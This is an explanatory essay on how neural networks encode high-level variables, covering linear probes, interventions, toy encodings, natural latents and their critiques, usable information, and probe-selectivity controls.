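# How neural networks encode high-level variables

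## What it means for a network to hold a high-level variable

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers that a training procedure has adjusted using examples. Its designers choose the procedure, the examples and the wiring, but not what the network computes between input and output, and none of its internal numbers is labelled. Researchers nevertheless describe networks in everyday terms. They might say that one language model represents whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and that another represents whose disc is on a given square of a game board. Quantities like these are high-level variables. Each has a set of possible values and belongs to a description simpler than the network itself. An encoding is the rule that matches those values to patterns of numbers inside the network.

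How a network encodes a variable matters to anyone who wants to inspect or correct the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, lists the aims of that research as evaluating, predicting and controlling behaviour. An auditor checking whether a model has detected that a request is dangerous needs to know which of many thousands of numbers to look at and what pattern to look for, and knowing only that danger is an important variable isn't enough to find either.

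### Activations, probes and interventions

A network computes in stages, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and usually passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. An activation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a layer computes for one input, and a neuron is one position in that list. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a small example, H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two layers, and Y is the output. X fully determines H₁, H₂ and Y. We can picture an activation as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, so the activations of a two-neuron layer are points on a plane.

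A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a variable from a network's activations, without changing the network. The simplest probe is linear. It computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant, which *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) writes as Wᵀa + b. For a yes/no variable, the sign of the result gives the prediction. If each activation had only two numbers and were plotted as a point, a straight line would separate the points the probe labels "yes" from those it labels "no".

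An intervention changes an activation while the network runs. A researcher might set a neuron to zero, or copy in the value it had on a different input, and then see what happens to the output.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe a well-known case in which researchers both read a variable from a network and changed it. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found a single neuron whose value predicted a review's sentiment as well as the best purpose-built systems of the time. They then held the neuron at zero while the network wrote text, and human judges found the text negative. Holding it at one produced positive text. The neuron determines only the tone of the text, not which character comes next.

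### Choosing a variable and encoding it

It is easy to confuse the question of which variables a good description of the world or the task contains with the question of how a particular network stores them.

Written numbers show the difference between a variable and its format. Suppose a farmer needs to record the number of sheep in a field. The variable is the number of sheep, and the farmer could write it in Arabic numerals, binary or Roman numerals, the three formats that *Towards a Computational Model of Reality* gives as examples. These formats carry the same number but make different properties of it easy to see. Divisibility by ten is visible at a glance in the Arabic numeral, and divisibility by eight in the binary one. *Definition of Representation by Marr* quotes the vision scientist David Marr on this trade-off: any representation makes some information explicit and pushes other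 information into the background, where it may be hard to recover.

A separate literature studies how to choose high-level variables, and it need not mention networks. *What is Abstraction?* starts with a detailed model of a system and a set of queries (things somebody wants to predict), then keeps exactly the information relevant to those queries. For a rotating gear, it might keep the speed and temperature but not the jitter of each atom. This procedure doesn't determine whether or how a network that has learned about gears encodes these variables in its neurons.

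Researchers have to answer both questions before they start an experiment on a network. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses the example of the position of the correct option in a four-choice question, a variable that someone has to propose before anyone can look for it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that training a probe also involves an assumption about form, since a linear probe can detect only what the network encodes linearly. If a probe fails, the network may lack the variable or may encode it in another form.

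### One bit stored in four ways

In a toy case, the variable is "the subject is plural", which is true for half of all inputs, and the layer has two neurons with values a₁ and a₂. The four encodings below show how widely answers to the second question can vary. "Free" means that a quantity varies with other things and is unrelated to whether the subject is plural.

| Encoding | Plural | Singular | Best score for one straight line | A change that turns singular into plural |
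|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | a₁ = 1, a₂ free | a₁ = −1, a₂ free | 100% | set a₁ to 1 |
| Slanted direction | a₁ + a₂ = 2, difference free | a₁ + a₂ = −2, difference free | 100% | add 2 to both numbers |
| Radius | distance 2 from the origin, random angle | distance 1 from the origin, random angle | 67% | double both numbers |
| Signs | (1, 1) or (−1, −1), equally often | (1, −1) or (−1, 1), equally often | 75% | flip the sign of one number |

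All four rows are equal by the usual measure of information. A fair yes/no variable has one bit of uncertainty before the activation is known. In every row, the activation fully determines the variable and leaves zero uncertainty, so it carries 1 − 0 = 1 bit about the variable.

A reader (any procedure that takes in an activation and returns a guess) gets very different results if it uses only one straight line. For the one-neuron encoding, the line a₁ = 0 makes no errors. For the slanted encoding, the line a₁ + a₂ = 0 also makes no errors, although either neuron alone may be a poor guide because a large difference between a₁ and a₂ can outweigh their sum.

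In the radius encoding the points lie on two circles, one inside the other. Suppose that the line passes at distance d from the origin and the reader answers "plural" for points beyond it. The share of a circle of radius r that lies beyond the line is arccos(d/r)/π as long as d is at most r, and zero after that. With half the inputs on each circle, the reader is right with probability

½ + [arccos(d/2) − arccos(d)] / 2π, for d between 0 and 1.

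A line through the centre scores ½, the same as guessing. Moving the line outwards raises the score at first, because the region beyond it loses points of the inner circle faster than points of the outer one. At d = 1 the line just touches the inner circle, so all the singular points are on the correct side, as are one third of the plural ones, because arccos(½) is a third of π. The score is then ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔. Moving the line further out only puts more plural points on the wrong side, and swapping the two answers never does better than chance, so ⅔ is the highest score a line can reach.

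The signs encoding puts its points on the four corners of a square, with the plural corners, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), diagonally opposite each other. The line a₁ + a₂ = 1 separates (1, 1) from the other three corners, so it misclassifies only (−1, −1). No line classifies all four correctly. If both plural corners are on one side of a line, so is the origin, which is their midpoint. But the origin is also the midpoint of the singular corners, so they can't both be on the other side.

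The layer holds all of the information about number. The scores of 67% and 75% are above chance but well below perfect, so somebody who saw only the scores might wrongly conclude that the layer holds just a faint or partial trace of it.

A similar effect may explain a result from a real network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white scored between 62% and 75%. When the researchers changed the variable to "mine or yours", relative to the player to move, the probes reached 99% at the fourth layer. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. So if a layer stores "mine or yours" along one direction and the player to move along another, colour depends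 exactly on whether the two signs agree. The match with the toy example's 75% ceiling is weak evidence, because real positions are not spread evenly over the four corners. Still, the low score came from the choice of variable, and a researcher who had tested only black and white would probably have attributed it to the encoding.

### Who must be able to read it

The ceilings of 67% and 75% apply only to readouts that use a single straight line, and a slightly more powerful readout exceeds both. For the signs encoding, two extra neurons that compute max(0, a₁ + a₂) and max(0, −a₁ − a₂) are enough, because their total is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ. For the radius encoding, three extra neurons are enough. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, and each returns the activation's projection onto its own direction, or zero if that is negative. Their total always lies between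 about 0.87 and 1 times the radius, so it is at most 1 for singular inputs and at least 1.73 for plural ones, and a threshold in between makes no errors. The next layer of a network contains ordinary neurons of this kind, so the rest of the network may be able to read a variable perfectly even if no straight line can separate its values at the current layer.

A strong probe can compute a variable itself instead of reading it from the network. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out that when a probe can approximate any function, its success may reflect its own power and not the activations under study. Even a linear probe can mislead, because a wide enough layer does much of the computation in advance. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt fed two hidden quantities through fixed random waves into a small untrained network.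 Once its layer had about a hundred neurons, a linear probe recovered the two quantities as well as it did from a trained network. A linear probe can also become able to read whether two signs agree in real models, which have far more than two neurons per layer. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that directions for "exactly one of these two properties holds" are common.

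In the extreme case, nobody can read the encoding. Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, in *Natural Abstractions*, give the example of a one-way permutation, a scrambling function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to undo. Scrambled activations contain all the information in the originals, but calling the variable "present" in them seems to make the word too broad to be useful. The definition therefore needs some limit on the methods allowed for reading a variable, and it is not obvious where to set that limit.

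### Whether the network uses it

If the next layer in the earlier one-neuron encoding gives a₁ a weight of zero and uses only a₂, a probe can still read number from a₁ without error, but setting a₁ to any value leaves the output unchanged. Li and colleagues describe this possibility more generally, with an activation that splits into two parts, one containing the variable and the other feeding the rest of the computation. Barez and colleagues mention leftovers from earlier processing as a likely source of such unused information.

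This is why interventions matter so much, and the right one depends on the encoding. As the last column of the table shows, adding a fixed vector flips number in the one-neuron and slanted encodings, but no fixed vector does so in the other two. In the radius encoding, for example, a fixed vector moves at most two of the singular points onto the outer circle. A researcher who tried only additions could see no clean effect and wrongly conclude that the network ignores number. Copying in the entire activation from a plural sentence works under all four encodings, but it also copies everything else in the activation, so it does little to locate the variable.

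In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) say that part of a system represents something only if the part carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the part can get it wrong. For example, if the plural pattern occurs on a singular sentence and the network then writes "are" instead of "is", the error can be understood as a mistake about number. The third condition is harder to test than the other two because it presupposes a standard for what the pattern should have been.

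### When two encodings count as the same

Rotating the page by 45 degrees and adjusting the scale turns the one-neuron encoding into the slanted one. Whether this makes them the same encoding depends partly on where in the network they are. In transformers, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation there singles out individual neurons, so rotating the whole list doesn't change the computation, provided that the parts of the network that read from it and write to it are adjusted to match. Inside a layer's own block of neurons, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation does change the computation.

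Looser standards treat more encodings as the same. Describing the radius encoding by distance and angle instead of a₁ and a₂ puts number in one coordinate by itself. For the signs encoding, replacing the pair (a₁, a₂) with (a₁ × a₂, a₂) makes the first entry 1 for plural and −1 for singular. This loses no information, because multiplying the two new entries together gives back a₁. If every reversible re-description is allowed, all four encodings therefore become cases of "one coordinate holds the variable". If only rotations and changes of scale are allowed, there are three kinds, and if no re-description is allowed, there are four. The standard matters when comparing two networks, because a probe fitted to a slanted encoding is of little use on a radius encoding, even though both networks hold the same variable.

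### Five views

Researchers have given at least five accounts of how a variable relates to a network's activations. The first defines variables by the information that different parts of a system share, without specifying how a network stores them. In the second, a network represents a variable if a decoder from some limited class, such as linear probes, can extract it. The third is a family of claims called the linear representation hypothesis, in which networks store variables along directions, or in flat subspaces, of activation space. In the fourth, the values of many variables lie along curves or curved surfaces, as when the days of the week form a circle. The fifth is based on the theory of causal abstraction. In this account, part of a network holds a variable if changing that part alters the network's output just as changing the variable would alter the result of a simpler algorithm.

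## Defining variables by shared information, without saying how they are stored

John Wentworth has worked since about 2020 on a theory that defines high-level variables by the information that parts of a system share. David Lorell has worked on it with him in recent years. The theory starts from a problem associated with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two models of the world can make the same predictions and still use different internal concepts. Yet in practice people mostly understand each other. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have found most of the candidate meanings before hearing the word. Wentworth and Lorell ask what would guarantee such agreement on concepts.

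A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that a model uses to explain its data and that need not appear directly in the data. For example, a coin's bias is a latent in a model of the coin's flips. The theory describes latents using only probabilities, so it applies equally to a person, a scientific theory and a neural network.

### Mediation and redundancy

The theory applies to a system that someone has divided into parts, called observables and written X₁ and X₂. In the standard example, the system is a gas at equilibrium and the parts are two chunks of it, some distance apart. Each observable is the complete state of one chunk, including the position and speed of every molecule.

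A latent Λ mediates between the observables if they are independent given Λ:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × P[X₂ | Λ].

Temperature mediates the information that the two chunks share. If we don't know the temperature, fast molecules in one chunk are evidence of fast molecules in the other. Once we know it, we learn almost nothing more about the second chunk from the first, because the chaotic motion of the molecules wipes out any other connection between the chunks.

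A latent is redundant if you can work it out from each observable alone. In symbols, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Temperature also comes very close to being redundant, since even a small chunk contains so many molecules that their average energy gives a precise estimate. A natural latent is a variable that both mediates and is redundant.

Each condition is trivial to satisfy without the other. The complete state of the first chunk satisfies mediation, because once we know it, the second chunk gives us no further information about the first, but this latent includes the motion of every molecule. A constant satisfies redundancy but carries no information. Mediation requires a latent to contain all the information that the parts share, and redundancy excludes everything else.

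The gas meets the conditions only approximately. Two records X₁ = (s, a) and X₂ = (s, b) meet them exactly if both contain the same string of bits s, and a and b are unrelated random entries. Here s is a natural latent because anyone can read it from either record and, given s, the rest of one record gives no information about the other.

Many systems have no natural latent. Suppose someone flips a coin twice, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The two flips match with probability ⅔, so they are not independent. All four outcomes are possible, so the only quantity that can be determined from either flip alone is a constant, which can't account for the dependence. The bias mediates between the flips, since they are independent given the bias, but one flip isn't enough to determine it. If we flip the coin 1,000 times and treat the first 500 flips as one observable and the last 500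 as the other, each half gives a good estimate of the bias, which becomes an approximate natural latent.

### A mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem concerns two latents, M and R, which may come from different people's models. If M mediates between the observables and R is redundant over them, then R is a function of M.

The proof is short when there are two observables. Suppose R is either "hot" or "cold", and let p be the probability of "hot" given a particular value of M. Because R is redundant, we can calculate it from either observable, and the two results always agree. But the observables are independent given M, so the first would give "hot" and the second "cold" with probability p(1 − p). This probability must be zero, so p is 0 or 1, which means that M determines R.

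A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant variable. Every other mediator therefore determines it, making it the smallest mediator, and it determines every other redundant variable, making it the largest redundant variable. It also follows that any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other.

The theorem applies to a language model that has read the subject of a present-tense sentence and is about to write the rest. The observables are the subject and the words that follow. Everything the model can use about the subject while writing is in the activations it carries forward, so those activations mediate between the two. If the model makes no agreement errors, a reader can tell whether the subject is plural from either "the dogs" or "are barking" alone, so number is redundant. (It isn't a natural latent here, because the two halves of the sentence share other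 information. For example, "dogs" makes "barking" more likely than "singing".) The activations must therefore determine number. We know this constraint on the network's contents without looking inside it, and it holds whether the network stores number in one neuron, along a slanted direction, as a radius or in the agreement of two signs.

### When one agent can guarantee a translation

The main result is about two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models assign the same probabilities to the observables X₁ and X₂ but may disagree about anything else. Each agent's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent over X₁ and X₂.

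If Alice's latent is redundant, the earlier theorem shows that Bob's latent determines it, because Bob's mediates. Conversely, suppose Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he chooses. Bob could choose the complete state of the first chunk, X₁, or of the second, X₂, since each mediates trivially. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which is the definition of redundancy.

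Alice can check the conditions using only her own model, without knowing how Bob thinks or what he is made of. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could check their concepts the same way. For example, if temperature is a natural latent over two parts of the world, any future theory that makes the same predictions about those parts and fully explains the connection between them will contain something that determines temperature.

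The guarantee holds only from Bob's latent to Alice's. Bob's latent may contain much information that Alice's doesn't, unless his is also a natural latent.

### How much error the guarantee tolerates

Real systems rarely satisfy the conditions exactly, so the theorems come with error bounds. These use conditional entropy, written H(R | M), which is the average number of bits of uncertainty about R that remain for somebody who knows M. The bounds are easiest to follow in the formulation of *A visual guide to natural latents*, which restates the conditions in terms of mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. For two observables,

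H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂).

The first term on the right is the information that the observables still share given M, which is zero if M mediates perfectly. The other two terms are the uncertainty about R that remains given each observable alone, and they are zero if R is perfectly redundant. Small errors in the conditions therefore lead to a small error in the conclusion.

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it 1,000 more times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority side of the first batch is almost redundant, because the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins with a bias close to ½, for which the two batches can have different majorities. If this error is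 counted once for each batch, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side. But the first batch determines its own majority exactly, so its error is zero and the bound drops to 0.058 bits. A normal approximation puts the actual uncertainty at about 0.04 bits.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether low conditional entropy implies anything more, such as a function of M that equals R with high probability. It does imply such a function when R has finitely many values. By a standard inequality, the best guess of R from M is wrong with probability at most half the conditional entropy in bits, so a bound of 0.12 bits means an error rate of at most 6%. But the bound doesn't limit how long it may take to compute that guess.

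### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's larger conjecture, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that a wide variety of minds and machines in the same environment will come to use the same high-level summaries of it. The theorems describe what follows if an agent uses a natural latent, but they don't establish the hypothesis because they don't show that an agent must use one.

Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal reasons to expect it anyway. A system that predicts one part of the world from another through limited memory or bandwidth benefits from keeping the smallest variable that still mediates between the two parts. A system that must reason reliably when individual inputs are wrong or missing benefits from tracking whatever it can recover from many of its inputs. A natural latent, where one exists, fits both descriptions.

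*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when systems share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems are similar. In one of its examples, two players play a game on a six-by-six grid of black or white pixels. The first player scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, while the second scores for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the inner square. If both must use short programs, the first will probably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle". A player with unlimited memory could store a separate rule for every pixel and develop no concepts.

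Wentworth replied that if systems with different goals or constraints did not converge, that would be one of the clearest refutations of the hypothesis, provided that their situations rewarded general-purpose abilities and the systems acquired them. Weaker or narrower systems may each use only some of the natural abstractions. As for the player with the long list of rules, an agent can always reason without abstractions by doing far more computation, or use a bad abstraction and make mistakes. Wentworth claims that reasoning has to use natural abstractions to be both efficient and correct.

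With this proviso, the pixel game is too narrow to count against the hypothesis. But the proviso also makes the hypothesis harder to test, since a defender can always say that a counterexample isn't general enough. A more serious problem is that the reply depends on some reasoning taking little computation, and neither mediation nor redundancy measures how much computation reasoning takes.

### A function that nobody can compute

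Jenner, Lang and Chan criticised the theory on this point in 2023 because all its results use information theory, and the mutual information between a variable and its encoding does not depend on how hard the encoding is to read. The extreme case is the one-way permutation mentioned earlier, which is quick to apply but infeasible to reverse.

A permutation f of n-bit strings never maps two strings to the same output, so the mutual information between a string s and its scrambled form f(s) is H(s), the maximum possible. Recovering s from f(s) by trying every string would take up to 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10⁷⁷ for 256 bits. Much of cryptography assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert.

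In the earlier example of two records that share a string s, suppose Alice's latent is s and Bob's is f(s). Bob's latent is redundant, because anyone can read s from either record and apply f. It also mediates, because f(s) determines s, and the records are independent given s. So both latents are natural, and by the theorem each is a function of the other. The inverse of f takes Bob's latent to Alice's, but nobody who has only f(s) can feasibly compute it. Translating from Alice's latent to Bob's is easy, but the theory doesn't capture this difference because it treats the two latents as equivalent.

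"Is a function of" is therefore a weaker relation than "can be translated into", and the practical hopes for the hypothesis depend on the stronger relation. Jenner, Lang and Chan note that people who expect shared abstractions to make AI safer generally assume the abstractions will be recognisably the same and fairly easy to translate.

The scrambling in this example matters only when Alice has to rely on Bob's latent, since she could read s from a record if she had one. An auditor is in the same position when a network has seen something the auditor hasn't. Scrambling also can't hide a variable that has two values and is stored by itself. If f acts only on "plural" and "singular", it produces two patterns, and one labelled example of each is enough to tell them apart. To hide grammatical number, a network would have to scramble it together with many other things. Cryptographers know how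 to build functions that make guessing one chosen bit of the input as hard as recovering the whole input.

Training seems very unlikely to produce anything of the kind, because later layers need to use what earlier ones have stored. Milder cases are a better guide to what the objection means in practice. Number stored as a radius and number stored along a straight direction are also functions of each other, so under the theory they are the same latent. Yet a probe that reads number without error from the straight direction gets it right from the radius at most two times in three.

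Wentworth fully accepted the criticism. He said he had worked mainly on encoding for the past month and probably would for some time. He described the earlier results as characterising the relationship between the high level and the high level. That seems right, since the theorems connect Alice's concept of temperature to Bob's, but don't connect either concept to the neurons that store it. Jenner, Lang and Chan thought that much of the theory might carry over to a version of information theory that counts only what a reader with limited computing power can extract, but that this might take a lot of new work.

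### Who chooses the observables

In the same critique, Jenner, Lang and Chan also object that the definition depends on how one divides the system into parts. They imagine two particles on a line that are always on the same side of the origin. If the observables are the two positions, the particles share information, because either position reveals the side. But physicists could just as well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance vector between the particles, and then the shared information disappears.

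This is easy to check with whole numbers, and the result is slightly worse for the theory. Suppose the eight arrangements below are equally likely.

| Positions | Side | Centre of mass | Gap (second minus first) | Same place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | right | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 3, 3 | right | 3 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 3 | right | 2 | 2 | no |
| 3, 1 | right | 2 | −2 | no |
| −1, −1 | left | −1 | 0 | yes |
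| −3, −3 | left | −3 | 0 | yes |
| −1, −3 | left | −2 | −2 | no |
| −3, −1 | left | −2 | 2 | no |

With the positions as observables, the side is a natural latent, because either position reveals it and the two positions are independent given the side. With the centre and the gap as observables, the side is no longer redundant, because every value of the gap occurs on both sides. The natural latent is now whether the particles are in the same place. The gap reveals this (it is zero if they are), and so does the centre (it is odd if they are). Given whether the particles are in the same place, the centre and the gap are independent. This latent is independent of the side, since the particles are in the same place in half of the arrangements on each side. Alice and Bob could therefore agree on the probability of every arrangement but, using different observables, have natural latents that reveal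 nothing about each other.

Wentworth answered that the physical world strongly favours one way of dividing it up. Causes act locally, so it makes sense to treat nearby patches of space and time as the parts, but not to blend the states of five patches that are far apart. Each patch can still be described in different ways, but the choice doesn't affect the information in it.

The critics remained doubtful. Describing many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it seems reasonable, but it involves all of them at once. Local transformations can also combine into a non-local one if many of them act on overlapping neighbourhoods. Locality probably rules out most of the perverse divisions, but it is less clear that it picks out a single one. In the 2025 theorem, Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents agree on some division.

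If the parts are neurons, which may seem the obvious choice for a neural network, the theory fails to locate number in the two-neuron layer that can store it in four ways. In each of the four, at least one neuron isn't enough on its own to work out number, so number isn't redundant over the neurons, even though the layer as a whole holds it perfectly.

Ordinary concepts raise a similar difficulty, because nobody can recognise a dog from a single atom. Wentworth has agreed that strict redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday abstractions. He has also agreed that the obvious weaker condition, that the variable can still be recovered after losing any one part, is too weak. He would like a condition in between, such as that most random samples of 2% of the atoms reveal the variable, but says the simple version of this doesn't work.

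### Work since the critique

Much of the work since 2023 has addressed a different gap in the theory, which concerns latents that satisfy a looser form of the conditions without being functions of the observables. Wentworth and Lorell call these latents stochastic. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a room whose temperature affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goosebumps. Given the temperature, the mirror and your skin are roughly independent. Once you have seen the mirror, checking your skin adds almost nothing to what you know about the temperature, and vice versa. But you can't determine the temperature from either observation. A deterministic latent in this room would be coarser, such as whether the temperature is in the range that fogs the mirror.

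If every system with an approximate stochastic natural latent also has an approximate deterministic one, theorists can work with the deterministic kind, which has a much cleaner translation guarantee, and lose little generality. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that every such system does, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step in it. A year later, after about a month of work with language models, Lorell published a new proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It shows that the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most a constant C times the total error of any stochastic one, and that the same C works for every pair of observables with finitely many values.

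Lorell's first value for C was 1,771, and later improvements reduced it to 96. That is still too large to be of much use, because a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits then guarantees only a deterministic latent with a total error below 0.96 bits, and a yes/no variable carries at most one bit. Numerical experiments suggest that the true constant is around 2, which would make the guarantee strong.

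None of these results deals with encoding. In the 2025 paper, translation is possible "in principle", but the agents must still work out which words refer to which latents. The Lean proof measures errors in bits, as the earlier theorems do, and shows that a suitable function of the observables exists without constructing it. Lorell would very much like a constructive proof, which might provide a way to calculate a natural latent from data about the world. A researcher would still have to find where and in what form a given network stores that latent.

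## Counting a variable as represented when a limited reader can extract it

In the second view, an activation can represent a variable for some readers but not for others, as the radius encoding does with number. Whether a network represents number therefore depends on which readers are allowed.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned the idea into a measurement. We choose a family V of predictors. Each one takes in an activation A and returns a probability for every value of the variable Y, and the family must also allow a predictor to ignore the activation. The loss on one input is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the true value, so an even guess between two values costs one bit. H_V(Y | A) is the lowest average loss that predictors in V can approach using the activation, and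 H_V(Y) is the lowest they can approach without it. The usable information is the drop in loss:

I_V(A → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | A).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. Smaller families can give very different values, as the four encodings of "the subject is plural" show.

| Encoding | Every function | Logistic probe | One line, any probability on each side | Logistic probe, one layer later |
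|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Slanted direction | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Radius | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.19 bits | 1 bit |
| Signs | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.31 bits | 1 bit |

A logistic probe is a linear probe that converts its weighted sum into a probability with an S-shaped curve. It can extract nothing from the radius and signs encodings. In both, every plural activation has an equally likely plural activation directly opposite it across the origin, and the same is true of singular activations, so reversing the sign of all the probe's weights leaves its average loss unchanged. Because this loss is a convex function of the weights, averaging the original and reversed weights gives a probe that does at least as well as either. The averaged weights are all zero, so this probe ignores the activation.

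The best lines nevertheless classified 67% and 75% of the inputs correctly. A reader that can assign any probability to each side of a line can therefore extract some information. In the signs encoding, a line can cut off one corner, which holds a quarter of the inputs, all plural. A third of the remaining inputs are plural, so the average loss is ¾ × 0.918 = 0.69 bits, and the usable information is 0.31 bits. Both families use one straight line, so calling a variable "linearly readable" doesn't specify how much information a reader can extract.

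The last column assumes that the next layer contains the few extra neurons described earlier, whose total differs between plural and singular. Usable information rises from zero to one bit, although nothing new has entered the network. Mutual information can't rise this way, because no processing of an activation can increase what it reveals about the input. Xu and colleagues compare this to an intercepted message, which is far more useful to its reader after decryption. They see the same thing in deep learning, where a network re-expresses an image layer by layer until a very simple reader can identify what is in it.

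The measure also separates the two latents in the one-way permutation example, which the theory of natural latents treats as equivalent. If V contains all predictors whose running time grows no faster than some power of the string's length n, a string s gives full information about its scrambled form f(s), but f(s) gives much less about s. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves that predicting f(s) first and s second gives a higher total loss than the opposite order, by a margin that eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n. This guarantee is weaker than a margin of n bits because one-wayness ensures only that an efficient guesser's success rate falls below 1/nᶜ for every c, and a success rate of 1/nᶜ corresponds to a loss of c log n.

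The asymmetry also appeared in a trained network. Rule 30 is a simple procedure that updates a row of black and white cells, and mathematicians believe, but have not proved, that it is hard to reverse. A transformer learned to predict the row after eight updates as well as possible, but it fell short of the best possible performance when it had to recover the original row.

### How strong a probe should be

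A probe's score alone doesn't show whether a layer holds a variable, because a weak probe can miss a variable that is there and a strong probe can compute the variable rather than read it from the layer.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check on strong probes. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word in English text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. ELMo can't have organised its activations around these arbitrary labels, so a probe can do well on them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

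| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real task, but the large one can memorise nearly anything about individual words, so its 97.3% is poor evidence about how ELMo organises grammar. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have a small lead in accuracy because word identity is easier to read from it.

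Barez and colleagues still recommend such controls, but a control helps only if it matches the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will produce the right answer. Copying works more often from some positions in the reasoning than from others, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes outscored those trained on shuffled labels, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

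### What a perfect probe would measure

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to weakening probes at all. They argued that the most accurate probe is the best one for measuring how much information activations hold about grammar. A probe's average loss equals the true remaining uncertainty plus the probe's own error, so a better probe gives a tighter estimate. They also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language includes remembering facts about its words.

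They then showed that this aim makes probing pointless. A network computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce identical activations, which is almost certain with real numbers, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from its activations. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same holds for an untrained network with random weights, as long as it also keeps sentences distinct, so a perfect probe would measure only a fact about English.

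Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, another language model from 2018, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of its sentence. Strong probes extracted more information about parts of speech from BERT than from fastText in only five of eleven languages, and the advantage was always less than 9%. For the grammatical relations between words, BERT's largest advantage was 12%, in English. In Turkish, BERT appeared to contain 4% less information about parts of speech than fastText. This is impossible for mutual information under their assumptions, because BERT's activations determine which word is present. The probes were therefore imperfect and measured usable information instead. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and call for a rigorous definition of how easy a variable is to extract.

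### Charging for the reader

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offered one such definition. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them all in as few bits as possible. A probe that predicts the labels well shortens the message because the sender only has to correct its mistakes. But the receiver also needs the probe, and a complicated probe takes many bits to describe.

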